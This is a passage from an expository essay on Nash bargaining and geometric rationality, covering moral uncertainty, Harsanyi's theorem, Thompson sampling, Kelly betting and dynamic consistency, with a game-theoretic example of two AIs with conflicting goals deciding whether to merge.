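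which falls to 0 at d_1 = −99. So theory 2 gets its way completely if theory 1 does so badly at the disagreement point that the option it dislikes is already a gain 99 times as large as the difference between the two options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition, and say it is unclear whether real cases meet it. They also doubt whether fanaticism is always a mistake.

#### The verdict

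In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of MEC. They have two main objections.

The first concerns risk. Suppose James must divide a budget between poverty relief and animal welfare, and each theory's utility is proportional to the money its cause receives. Splitting the budget, which many people find natural, can maximise the Nash product, but a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole budget gives the same product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the budget would be equally happy with the toss.

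The second concerns the size of the bargain. Jenny has equal credence in two theories and, like Ann and Bob with their trip, faces two choices that matter differently to each theory. Each theory gets an expected value of 0 if the theories bargain over the choices separately, and 9 out of a possible 10 if they bargain over both together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see any bargain that covers less than a lifetime of choices as arbitrary, but nobody can plan all those choices at once.

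Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover the plans that a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both choices together, so she should. This seems reasonable for her, but it makes the result depend on how far ahead someone can plan.

Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a milder claim from the published version of the paper, that the bargaining approach is not obviously superior to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

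The replies don't settle whether a person should act on the lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss someone who has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. If the lottery gives each theory a chance proportional to its credence, the man has a 10 per cent chance of dying. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which the person takes whichever option would have the highest probability in the lottery. This saves the man, but when the theories conflict completely, it also removes the proportional influence that motivated their proposal.

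### Splitting one goal into several

If every goal on a list gets the same weight, someone can increase a goal's influence by listing it more than once. Suppose that n goals each favour a different action, and we replace one of them with m identical copies. There are now n + m − 1 goals, and m of them favour the same action, so its probability rises from 1/n to

m/(n + m − 1).

With ten goals, listing one of them twice raises its share from 10 to 18 per cent. Listing it ten times raises its share to 53 per cent and lowers each of the other nine to about 5 per cent.

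The remedy is to divide the goal's weight among its copies. If the copies have weights a and b, their part of the product is

U^a × U^b = U^{a+b},

which is the same as for one goal with the combined weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence and count it in favour of the weighted Nash solution. "My favourite theory" lacks it. If a theory with 60 per cent credence becomes two copies with 30 per cent each, a rival with 40 per cent becomes the favourite.

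The proposal by Kaczmarek and colleagues isn't fully protected either, because it gives each theory an equal exponent. In the case where Jane has 80 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, suppose we list it as two identical theories with 40 per cent each. The fallback stays the same, but total utilitarianism now has two of the three exponents, and spending on fertility treatment rises from 56 to 60 per cent.

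Dividing the weight works for exact copies, but not for parts that differ. When Garrabrant replaced one gaming goal with five, one for each possible world, the saving goal's gain fell from 12 to 10, even though the combined weight of the gaming goals stayed at 1/3. A single gaming goal allows all play in one world to be traded for more play in another, but five separate goals don't, because each must get some play in its own world. So someone still has to decide what counts as one goal, even if splitting it can't change its total weight.

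### Groups that bargain with groups

The same question arises when agents form groups before they bargain. Suppose that a group with weight W gives its members weights b_j, which sum to 1, and scores each option by the weighted geometric mean of their gains. If the group then bargains with other groups, its part of the overall product is

(Π U_j^{b_j})^W = Π U_j^{W b_j}.

Member j has the exponent W b_j, as if all the agents had bargained directly with those weights. Nesting weighted geometric means therefore does not change the result, however many layers there are.

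This requires the group's weight to be the sum of its members' weights. If one agent bargains with a group of three and each side gets half the weight, the single agent gets its action half the time and each group member gets its own only a sixth of the time.

It also requires every group's disagreement value to be zero. Let G_B and G_C be the scores of two equally weighted groups, and let D_B and D_C be the scores they would have without a deal. The product of their gains is

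(G_B − D_B)(G_C − D_C) = G_B G_C − D_B G_C − D_C G_B + D_B D_C.

The last term is constant, and a direct bargain with zero points at 0 would maximise the first. The two middle terms can change the choice. They vanish only if D_B and D_C are both zero, meaning that each group has at least one member who would gain nothing without the other group. Such a member has little reason to belong to its own group.

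For example, suppose four equally weighted agents each want a different action and would get nothing if none of them cooperated. A direct bargain gives each action a probability of 1/4. Now suppose the first two form group B, the other two form group C, and each member of B could get 0.1 without C. Then D_B = 0.1 and D_C = 0, and the best bargain gives B's two actions a probability of 0.3 each and C's two actions 0.2 each.

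Grouping can also hide which member has the better fallback. If B's members would get 0.16 and 0.04 without C, B's score would be √(0.16 × 0.04) = 0.08, and the bargain between groups would give them 0.29 each. If all four agents bargained directly from their individual fallbacks, the two members would get 0.36 and 0.24, so the first member has a reason to bargain alone.

### Where do the weights come from?

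Equal weights are the obvious choice for people who each have an equal claim. They work less well for goals, theories or groups, since someone first has to decide how many there are. A federation, for instance, could weight its states equally, which favours people in small states, or by population, which leaves small states with little say.

Credences solve the counting problem for moral theories, because splitting a theory into copies doesn't change its total credence. But a theory's share of the money needn't match its credence. With total utilitarianism's credence fixed at 80 per cent, its preferred cause got between 10 and 64 per cent of Jane's budget, depending on the zero point and the exponents.

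Contributions can set the weights when the agents bring their own resources, as donors and shareholders do. This gives people a reason to take part, but it gives the rich more influence. Bargaining power (patience or skill) may help predict what negotiators will agree on, but it doesn't show that the stronger side deserves more. Giving more weight to agents who care more would bring back the comparison between agents that the product avoids.

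Behind the veil of ignorance, a person's weight is the chooser's probability of turning out to be that person. For a fixed population, equal probabilities seem natural. If the choice affects who will be born, the chooser also needs probabilities of being people who may never exist, and the thought experiment doesn't determine what those should be.

Goals within one person have no contributions or votes to count. The person could instead weight each goal by the share of their time they think it deserves. If the goals conflict completely and their zero points are at 0, the Nash solution gives each goal exactly that share, so bargaining adds nothing to the person's own judgement. Bargaining can help only when some options serve several goals or when the person can trade one decision against another.

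## Does the combined agent maximise anything?

When ten agents who each want a different resource draw lots for a single action, they choose a lottery that maximises the Nash product. The group doesn't produce as many bananas, pearls or total items as it could, so someone who saw only its output might conclude that it has no goal. The Nash product is a property of the whole lottery, and we can't reproduce it by scoring the outcomes one at a time.

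### Why no utility function prefers the lottery

Suppose we try to give the group a utility function u, which assigns a number to the outcome of each action. If the group takes action a with probability p_a, its expected utility is

Σ p_a u(a) ≤ Σ p_a × max u = max u,

where max u is the utility of the best action. The two sides are equal only if every action in the lottery has that utility.

A lottery can therefore tie with the best action but can't beat it. This holds for any u, even one that rewards equality between the agents. If the concert is worth 9 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and the hike is worth 0 to Ann and 6 to Bob, their fair coin has a Nash product of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5, while either plan alone has a product of 0. No utility function over outcomes can rank the coin above both plans.

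Taking logarithms would not turn the group into an expected-utility maximiser in this case, although *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests it would. The Nash rule averages each agent's gain over the lottery before taking logarithms, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would have to take the logarithm of each agent's gain from each outcome and then average. Every outcome here gives one friend nothing, so that average is minus infinity for every lottery.

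We could also change what counts as an outcome, so that "the hike after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the hike without a toss". We can then give every outcome of a lottery a utility equal to the lottery's Nash product, and the lottery's expected utility will also equal its Nash product. But the same trick works for any other way of scoring lotteries, so we learn nothing about the Nash product from it.

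The product of two expected gains is sometimes an ordinary expected value. Suppose a puzzle needs two more pieces and two people each search for one. If their searches are independent, the chance of completing the puzzle is the product of their chances of success, so anyone who wants only the finished puzzle should maximise that product. Ann's and Bob's gains aren't independent, because one draw settles both. Whenever Ann gets the concert, Bob doesn't get the hike, so the chance that both get what they want is zero under every lottery.

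### The weighted sum behind the product

The lottery can still tie for the largest value of some weighted sum, and the Nash solution always does. By the test for the best mixture, no action has a value of Σ w_i u_i(a)/U_i above 1, and every action in the mixture has a value of exactly 1. So the Nash solution maximises the weighted sum of the agents' utilities in which agent i has the coefficient

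c_i = w_i/U_i.

In the original example with three plans, the coefficients are 0.094 for Ann and 0.151 for Bob. The meal has a lower weighted sum than the concert and the hike, which tie with each other and with every lottery between them.

If each agent wants something different, U_i = w_i v_i and the coefficients become

c_i = w_i/(w_i v_i) = 1/v_i.

Every action now scores v_i × 1/v_i = 1, so they all tie, as they did under relative utilitarianism. The weights have also cancelled out. A group that draws lots at 50:50 and one that draws them at 90:10 maximise the same sum, so the sum can't explain why their probabilities differ.

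The coefficients also depend on the options. If only the concert and the hike are available, and each is worth something to only one friend, the coefficients are 1/9 for Ann and 1/6 for Bob. If the restaurant reopens, Bob's expected gain rises from 3 to 3.6 and his coefficient falls to 0.139, while Ann's stays the same. We can find a sum that fits each choice, but only after solving the bargaining problem.

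The reverse is also possible. Take any efficient lottery in which everyone gains, and suppose that it maximises a sum with coefficients c_i. It is then the Nash solution for the weights

w_i = c_i U_i/Σ c_j U_j.

For instance, if Ann and Bob always choose the concert in the original example, they maximise the weighted product that gives Ann a weight of 0.85. So when we describe a group as maximising some weighted product, we say little more than that its choice is efficient. The description becomes informative only if we fix the weights before seeing the choice.

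Small changes in the agents' weights affect the sum and the product very differently. Suppose two agents are in complete conflict and their actions tie under the sum. If we raise one agent's coefficient by 1 per cent, the sum is largest only when that agent always gets its way. If we raise an agent's weight in the product from 0.50 to 0.51, its action becomes one percentage point more likely. The online essay *Total utilitarianism is fine* explains this difference by curvature. In complete conflict, the efficient points for two agents lie on a straight line. Points with equal sums also lie on a straight line, so the two lines can coincide. Points with equal products form a curve, which touches the line of efficient points at one point. Maximising the smallest of the agents' suitably weighted gains can also single out any efficient point.

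### Harsanyi's theorem

A group that wants its own utility function has few options besides a weighted sum. John Harsanyi proved this in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which Diamond later criticised. At the time, many economists had given up on adding utilities. Abram Bergson had recommended a general social welfare function instead, whose form each person could choose by their own ethical judgement.

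Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three premises:

- The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- So does each agent's ranking.
- If every agent considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If some agent also considers it better, the group does too.

It follows that the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Harsanyi's main text used a weaker form of the last premise, which requires only that the group be indifferent when every agent is. The weaker form allows zero or even negative weights. Harsanyi suggested the stronger form in a footnote.

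Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also give an intuitive proof, which we can adapt to gains. Let V(x, y) be the group's utility for an outcome that gives Ann a gain of x and Bob a gain of y, and set V(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two fair coin tosses. One is between (x, y) and (0, 0), so both friends win or both lose. The other is between (x, 0) and (0, y), so exactly one of them wins. Ann has an even chance of x under both tosses and Bob has an even chance of y, so both friends are indifferent between the tosses. By the last premise, the group is too. Since the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility,

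½V(x, y) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(x, 0) + ½V(0, y),

and therefore V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y). When only Ann's gain varies, the group has to rank lotteries as she does, so V(x, 0) must be ax for some positive number a. In the same way, V(0, y) is by. The group's utility is therefore ax + by. (This short version assumes that the outcomes (x, 0) and (0, y) exist. The general theorem doesn't need them.)

If x and y are both 4, each toss gives the friends expected gains of (2, 2) and a Nash product of 4, which is consistent with the step that uses the last premise. However, the product for a toss isn't the average of the products for its outcomes. One toss has outcomes with products of 16 and 0, which average 8, while the other's are both 0. The Nash rule satisfies the last premise as long as everyone's expected gain is positive, but it violates the independence axiom, which is one of Harsanyi's axioms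 for the group's own ranking.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. In a complete conflict, almost any weights give one agent everything. Only weights of exactly 1/v_i produce a tie, and even then the group has no reason to prefer one lottery to another.

Letting agents leave some comparisons open doesn't by itself replace the weighted sum with a product. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study agents with incomplete preferences, each represented by a set of utility functions rather than one. They extend the Pareto principle to cases where some agents reserve judgement. Under this principle, every combination of the agents' utility functions has a corresponding social utility function, which is again a weighted sum.

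Greaves divides the objections to Harsanyi into those about the technical statement of the theorem, those about its premises, and those about whether the utilities in the sum measure well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark made the third kind of objection, arguing that a sum of utilities derived from choices between lotteries need not be a sum of well-being. Greaves thinks their dispute with Harsanyi is mostly about words, because "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one. A defender of the Nash product has to dispute a premise instead, since the product isn't a sum of utilities on any scale.

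### A preference or a procedure?

Some critics conclude from Harsanyi's theorem that the Nash product is a procedure for making decisions, like a voting system, rather than a description of a group's preferences. They argue that preferences should satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and Harsanyi showed that only weighted sums do so while respecting everyone's interests. A group may still have good practical reasons to use the Nash product, such as the difficulty of getting people to reveal what they want. One critic of Garrabrant also objected to the name "geometric rationality", because it suggests a rival theory of rationality when economists already call the method Nash bargaining.

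Garrabrant accepts that his agents violate the axioms and proposes a wider definition of rationality. An agent is geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric mean of expected utilities, taken over one or more utility functions. An expected-utility maximiser is the special case with a single function. In reply to the critic, he asked why one partner in a marriage can have preferences if the couple can't. Garrabrant thinks one person may also have several kinds of preferences that deserve fair treatment.

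The reply is persuasive against anyone who thinks a group is the wrong kind of thing to have preferences. With fixed weights and a fixed disagreement point, the Nash product gives the couple a complete and transitive ranking of the lotteries that leave both partners better off. That is enough to predict what the couple will choose from any set of such lotteries. The reply is less persuasive against someone who reserves "preference" for rankings that satisfy independence, because they can answer that a person whose goals are combined by bargaining doesn't have preferences in this sense either.

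Peitler distinguishes two standards of consistency. The first requires a group to use the same ranking whatever options it faces. The second requires the group's choice from each set of options to be one that some expected-utility maximiser would make, but allows a different utility function for each set. The Nash rule meets only the first standard. Relative utilitarianism meets only the second, so its ranking can change with the options, which is why losing the hike made Ann and Bob switch from the concert to the meal. Neither rule, then, behaves quite like a single agent with a fixed utility function.

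Peitler uses the latter standard and thinks an arbitrator can be fair by giving every party equal consideration, without giving them equal prospects. He notes that arbitrators of the American Arbitration Association decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But arbitrators usually have a contract or a law to apply, so their record is weak evidence about what to do when neither side has the better claim, which is when a coin toss seems most attractive.

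### Two AIs with incompatible goals

The dispute matters in practice if agents can build a new agent to act for them. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, which involves the cost of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Two AIs would face the same choice, but merging might suit them better because they could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

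Two months later, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) described a case where this plan fails. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and they could both fail by fighting a destructive war or by taking half the universe each.

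Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge, and the merged AI would have a 90 per cent chance of success if it made paperclips and an 88 per cent chance if it made staples. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it always makes paperclips. The staple AI knows this and refuses to merge. Giving staples a 3 per cent larger coefficient doesn't help, since the merged AI would then always make staples and the paperclip AI would refuse. A fair coin toss gives the AIs chances of 45 and 44 per cent, which both might prefer to a war. But no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers the toss to both of its outcomes. Dai concludes that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is "irrational" by the usual definition, and that we need a broader definition of rationality.

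The toss can be weighted. If a war would give the paperclip AI a 50 per cent chance of success and the staple AI 20 per cent, the paperclip AI would refuse an even toss that gave it only 45 per cent. As in any other bargain, what each AI could get without a deal determines the range of odds both would accept.

The failure also depends on the AIs knowing the chances of success before they merge. Suppose they know only that one goal has a 90 per cent chance of success and the other a 50 per cent chance, with each equally likely to be the easier one. A merged AI that maximises the sum would find out which goal is easier and pursue it, so each of the original AIs expects a 45 per cent chance of success. Choosing the goal by coin toss, without finding out which is easier, would give each only 35 per cent. Both therefore prefer the merged AI that maximises a sum, because their ignorance already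 gives them equal prospects.

#### Tossing the coin first

One reply to Dai is that the AIs could hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and then build a new AI to maximise the winner's utility function. The new AI would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Only the agreement to toss the coin would be unusual, which supports critics who call the Nash product a procedure.

The reply works for paperclips and staples, but choosing a winner is random dictatorship, which can miss a compromise. If another plan gave each AI a 60 per cent chance of getting what it wants, they would do better to build an AI that follows that plan. In general, they can draw an action from the Nash mixture and build an AI to carry it out. Every action in the mixture maximises the sum with coefficients w_i/U_i, so the new AI would still maximise a utility function.

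They could also build the AI first, give it that sum, and tell it which lottery to use to break ties. But if the chance of making staples rose from 88 to 89 per cent after the merger, the tie would disappear and the AI would always make staples. Tossing the coin first avoids this, but both AIs must give up control before they know the result.

#### Different beliefs

Dai gives another example in which the AIs disagree about facts. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it gives each guess a 45 per cent chance. An attempt is then worth 1.35, less than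 2, so the merged AI tries neither guess. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

A rule that evaluates each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it would let both AIs try. Both would approve in advance, although at most one guess can be right. It is debatable whether the rule has succeeded here, since the AIs agree only because they disagree about the facts. They might do better to examine why they are both so confident.

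### What to average and what to multiply

The Nash product averages within each agent and multiplies across agents. Garrabrant calls the line between these two steps the boundary between the arithmetic and the geometric mean. He generalises it from single agents to clusters, which can contain several people, goals or possible situations. Within a cluster we take an arithmetic mean, and across clusters a geometric one. If cluster k has weight W_k and its members have weights b_j within it, the group maximises

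Π_k (Σ_j b_j U_j)^{W_k}.

Within a cluster, one member's gain can outweigh another's smaller loss, even if some members end up with nothing. Garrabrant calls this letting the members exploit each other. Each cluster as a whole is still guaranteed a share.

Suppose four people with equal weights each want a different action, worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 to them on a scale they all accept. The result depends on how we group them:

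| Clusters | Chances of the four actions | Expected gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| The first two and the last two | 50%, 0%, 50%, 0% | 5, 0, 3, 0 | 8 |
| Four separate people | 25% each | 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 | 7 |

With larger clusters, the total rises and more people get nothing. One cluster containing everybody gives the ordinary sum.

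Clusters can also be too small. Garrabrant warns that a group might then take actions in proportion to their utilities, "effectively never maximizing at all". Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. A pays off in 70 per cent of rounds and B in the other 30 per cent. If we treat "A pays this time" and "B pays this time" as two agents with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each wants only its own option. The Nash product then selects A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. This is called probability matching, and it wins with a probability of

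0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Always choosing A wins 70 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more than matching. If two people owned the options, matching would give B's owner a share. But here the same person gets the winnings in every case, so nobody benefits from matching, and the two possibilities belong in one cluster.

Garrabrant doesn't give a general rule for drawing the boundary. He thinks it depends on context, and that he would let his own goals exploit each other in some cases but not others. Some readers suggested averaging where the members have a common unit and would make sacrifices for each other, and multiplying where they don't. This fits side payments, where agents with a common currency maximise the total and bargain only over how to divide it. It works less well for a family, whose members may make sacrifices for each other without being able to compare their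 gains.

A lot therefore depends on the boundary. The three rows of the table come from the same people, utilities and equal weights, so the Nash product alone doesn't determine how much a group should give up to ensure that everyone gets a share.

### Thompson sampling

Matching can be useful when an agent doesn't yet know which option is best. In Thompson sampling, an agent assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about its environment, samples one according to these probabilities, and takes the action that would be best if it were true. The agent then observes the result, updates the probabilities and samples again. It therefore takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best.

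Garrabrant derives this from the Nash product by treating each hypothesis as an agent. A hypothesis's weight is its current probability, and its gain is the probability that the combined agent takes the action that is best under that hypothesis. If each hypothesis has a different best action, we again have p_i = w_i. If several share the same best action, that action's probability is their combined weight.

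Matching now applies only to uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, which is a better boundary. A hypothesis can itself involve chance, such as "A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent". The agent averages over that chance when it works out what the hypothesis recommends, so this hypothesis always recommends A.

To see how this changes with evidence, suppose the agent is sure that one option pays off 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but it starts with no idea which is which. A win from A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and so does a loss from B. Opposite results divide the odds by the same number. If A is in fact better, the agent's chances are as follows:

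| Results favouring A, minus results favouring B | Chance of choosing A | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% |
| 3 | 93% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 69% |

As evidence arrives, the agent's win rate approaches the 70 per cent it could achieve by always choosing A. In this example it would learn just as fast by always taking the option that currently looks better, because a result from either option is equally informative. It would also win more often along the way.

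Thompson sampling helps when the agent can learn about an action only by taking it. Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that thinks a certain action might get it eaten by wolves. If it always maximises its expected reward for the current day, it might avoid the action for ever and never discover that there are no wolves. A standard remedy is to take a random action with a small probability ε each day, but if ε stays fixed, the agent keeps making random choices after it has learned everything it needs.

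Lowering ε over time can fail too. Suppose that ε is 1/t on day t, and that the feared wolves would appear only on days that are powers of 2. The chance that the agent never experiments on any of these days from day 2 onwards is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29.

So there is at least a 29 per cent chance that the agent never tests its fear, and those days could be the ones that matter most. Under Thompson sampling, the hypothesis about wolves influences the agent only while it has some probability, which falls whenever the agent takes the feared action and survives. Garrabrant sketches a proof that the agent's chance of taking the best action approaches 1 if it initially gave the true hypothesis a positive probability and the best action is always better than the others by at least some fixed amount.

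The example assumes that the agent can recover from its experiments. If the wolves might be real, a single test could be fatal, so avoiding them could be wise. The example also compares Thompson sampling with an agent that considers only one day's reward. An expected-utility maximiser that plans over many days would sometimes experiment too, because what it learns today can improve its later choices. Thompson sampling is a simple way to explore, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must prefer lotteries.

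### Kelly betting

In Kelly betting, a gambler divides their wealth between possible outcomes instead of picking one at random. Let w_i be the probability of outcome i, and suppose that a dollar bet on it returns o_i dollars if it happens and nothing otherwise. A gambler with wealth W who bets a fraction p_i on each outcome ends up with p_i o_i W if outcome i happens. The weighted geometric mean of these amounts is

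Π (p_i o_i W)^{w_i}.

This has the same form as the Nash product for single-objective actions, with o_i W in place of v_i, so it is largest at p_i = w_i for any odds o_i.

Suppose that a correct bet on either option, A or B, doubles the stake. A gambler with 100 dollars bets 70 on A and 30 on B, and ends up with 140 dollars if A pays and 60 if B does. Since 30 dollars on A and 30 on B cancel out, the gambler can get the same result by betting 40 dollars on A and keeping 60.

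Betting everything on A gives a larger expected wealth after one round, 140 dollars instead of 116. After ten rounds, a gambler who always bets everything on A has about 2,890 dollars on average, and one who divides the money has 441. But the gambler who bets everything goes broke at the first loss, and has only a 2.8 per cent chance of avoiding one in ten rounds. With seven wins and three losses, the most likely result, the gambler who divides has 228 dollars. Picking A or B at random with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent and betting everything on it would be worse still, because the chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.58^10, or 0.4 per cent.

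Kelly betting is consistent with expected utility theory. A Kelly bettor maximises the geometric mean of final wealth across outcomes, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so the bettor never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes. The Nash product violates independence only because it averages each agent's utility over a lottery before multiplying the averages together.

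Garrabrant justifies the division by fairness. He treats each possible outcome as the owner of a share of the gambler's wealth, which the other outcomes shouldn't be able to take. A second reason, which doesn't depend on fairness, is that when gains compound over many rounds, a gambler who maximises the geometric mean almost certainly ends up richer than one who consistently bets a different fraction. Someone who can play only one round and values every dollar equally doesn't have this second reason, and should bet everything on A.

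## Can a group that chooses this way keep to its plan?

A common defence of the independence axiom is that a group that violates it may later change its plan and lose by doing so. The plan it likes best today may look worse tomorrow, even if the plan allowed for everything that has happened since.

Garrabrant, who rejects the axiom, uses the example of the married couple who must settle in either Atlanta, which Alice prefers, or Boston, which Bob prefers. There is also an 80 per cent chance that Bob will be offered a job in California next week, and both agree to move there if he is. They still have to decide where to live if he isn't. Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the numbers in this table are illustrative. Alice and Bob have equal weights, and each one's zero point is 0.

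| City or plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.6 | **0.24** |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.86 | **0.378** |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.368 |

Without the job, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80 per cent chance of the job, they do better by naming Atlanta as their second choice. Alice then expects 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 and Bob expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86.

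The group ranks the two plans in the opposite order from Atlanta and Boston themselves, which breaks the independence axiom. The plans mix the same 80 per cent chance of California into each option, and under the axiom this should not change the ranking.

The ranking of Boston and Atlanta flips because the product responds to proportional changes in utility. If they are the only options, moving from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's utility by half and cuts Bob's by half, which lowers the product. But Bob already expects a lot from California, so changing the second choice from Boston to Atlanta lowers his expected utility by only 6.5 per cent, while raising Alice's by 10 per cent. If the couple must name one city as the second choice, Atlanta becomes the better one once the chance of California is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

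In this example, the couple wouldn't want to draw lots between the two cities. Boston alone is better than any such lottery, and with an 80 per cent chance of California, Atlanta is a better second choice than any lottery.

### How a trader could exploit the couple

Suppose a trader knows how the couple rank their options.

1. The trader offers them either plan for free, and they choose the one with Atlanta.
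2. The job offer doesn't come, so they are due to move to Atlanta.
3. The trader offers to send them to Boston instead, for a fee. They compare the two cities afresh, find that 0.24 is more than 0.18, and pay.

The couple end up in Boston, as they would have under the other plan, but they have also paid the fee. If the fee lowers each person's utility by 0.05, Boston's product falls to 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.1925, which is still higher than Atlanta's. At the start, Alice's expected utility is 0.39 and Bob's is 0.91, both lower than the 0.40 and 0.92 they would have expected under the plan they turned down.

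The trader can do this only once. When the couple compare the cities from scratch, they prefer Boston, so they won't pay to go back to Atlanta. This limits the loss, but both of them are still worse off by their own standards.

### Keeping to the plan

Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* discusses three kinds of agent that might face such a choice. A myopic agent always does what looks best at the time, like the couple who pay the trader. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and keeps to it.

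A sophisticated couple would foresee that they will want Boston if California falls through, so they would name Boston from the start. The trader then earns nothing, but the couple don't get the plan they ranked first. They would each accept a loss of up to about 0.008 in utility for an arrangement that forced them to move to Atlanta.

Garrabrant's couple are resolute. They turn down the trader's offer because, as a couple, they don't want to switch. Bob did very well in the possible worlds where he got the job, so it is fair that he does less well in this one. Garrabrant calls this being updateless. The couple know that California is no longer possible, but they still choose as if planning for all the possibilities they faced at the start.

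A couple that does this can't be exploited in the way described above, but it has to consider its past chances as well as its current options. For example, two couples could have the same tastes and the same choice between Atlanta and Boston, yet one should pick Atlanta and the other Boston because only the first once had a good chance of going to California.

The group also has to hold Bob to the agreement. Once the job has fallen through, Bob's utility would be 0.6 in Boston and only 0.3 in Atlanta. He maximises expected utility, so his lost chance of California doesn't make Atlanta any better for him. If Alice expects him to insist on Boston, the plan with Atlanta isn't really available to them.

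The hardest requirement is an agreed starting point. Suppose that a year ago there was an even chance that Alice's work would take the couple to Denver, which is worth 1 to her and 0.4 to Bob, but this didn't happen. If they still count that chance, the plan with Boston gives Alice 0.70 and Bob 0.66, for a product of 0.462, while the plan with Atlanta gives them 0.72 and 0.63, for 0.454. So the couple should move to Boston if they plan from last year, but to Atlanta if they plan from last week.

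Garrabrant also applies the idea to plans that nobody made. In a second version of the story, Bob has already accepted the job when its funding disappears overnight, and the couple had never discussed Atlanta or Boston. Garrabrant thinks they could do what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it in advance. This makes the starting point harder to choose, because there is no date on which they actually agreed.

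### Chances that didn't come off

Economists had defended this kind of backward-looking choice long before Garrabrant. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that people who violate independence shouldn't treat a risk they have already run as if it had never existed. He described such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. Someone who reasons this way still counts the lost possibilities when ranking the remaining options. The couple would therefore still compare 0.378 with 0.368 after California has fallen through, so they would still prefer Atlanta and wouldn't be tempted to switch.

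Machina's argument works best for a single person who has borne the risk and now has to choose. It works less well for the couple, because Bob's own interests can conflict with their joint ranking even when that ranking stays the same, so they still need some way to hold him to the plan.

The same problem arises when the loser of a coin toss asks for another one. Suppose again that the concert is worth 9 to Ann only and the hike is worth 6 to Bob only. They toss a fair coin and the concert wins. If they then apply the Nash product again, going to the concert scores zero and tossing again scores 13.5, so they should toss again. The same is true after every later toss, so they would never go anywhere.

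Bradley and Stefánsson explain why one more toss wouldn't be fair. If the friends toss again whenever Ann wins, but not when Bob does, Ann has to win twice, so her overall chance falls to one quarter and Bob's rises to three quarters. This plan has a Nash product of 10.1, compared with 13.5 for a single toss. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention another possible explanation, that after the toss the winner has a right to the prize and the loser no longer has a claim to it.

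The friends also have to agree what heads means before they see how the coin lands. If they have already seen heads, agreeing that heads means the concert is the same as choosing the concert. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore accept that people who want to be fair will sometimes avoid learning a result too early, and they don't see this as irrational, since the information would only make it harder to be fair.

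One of Garrabrant's critics thinks it makes no sense to randomise your own actions, because once you have all the information you will act on, you know what you will do, and that action has probability 1. That is true after the toss, but the probabilities in the Nash product belong to the plan, which the friends choose before it.

Bradley and Stefánsson also have a more general argument for keeping to the plan. They imagine that someone must give a prize either to one particular person or, at a small cost, to whichever of two other people wins a coin toss. She might choose the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. After the toss, she could avoid the cost by giving the prize to the first person. They think she has a reason not to, because a chance can be good for someone in itself, even if that person doesn't win, and going back on the toss would take that benefit away. She can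 foresee that she will have this reason, so she can be sophisticated and still keep to her plan.

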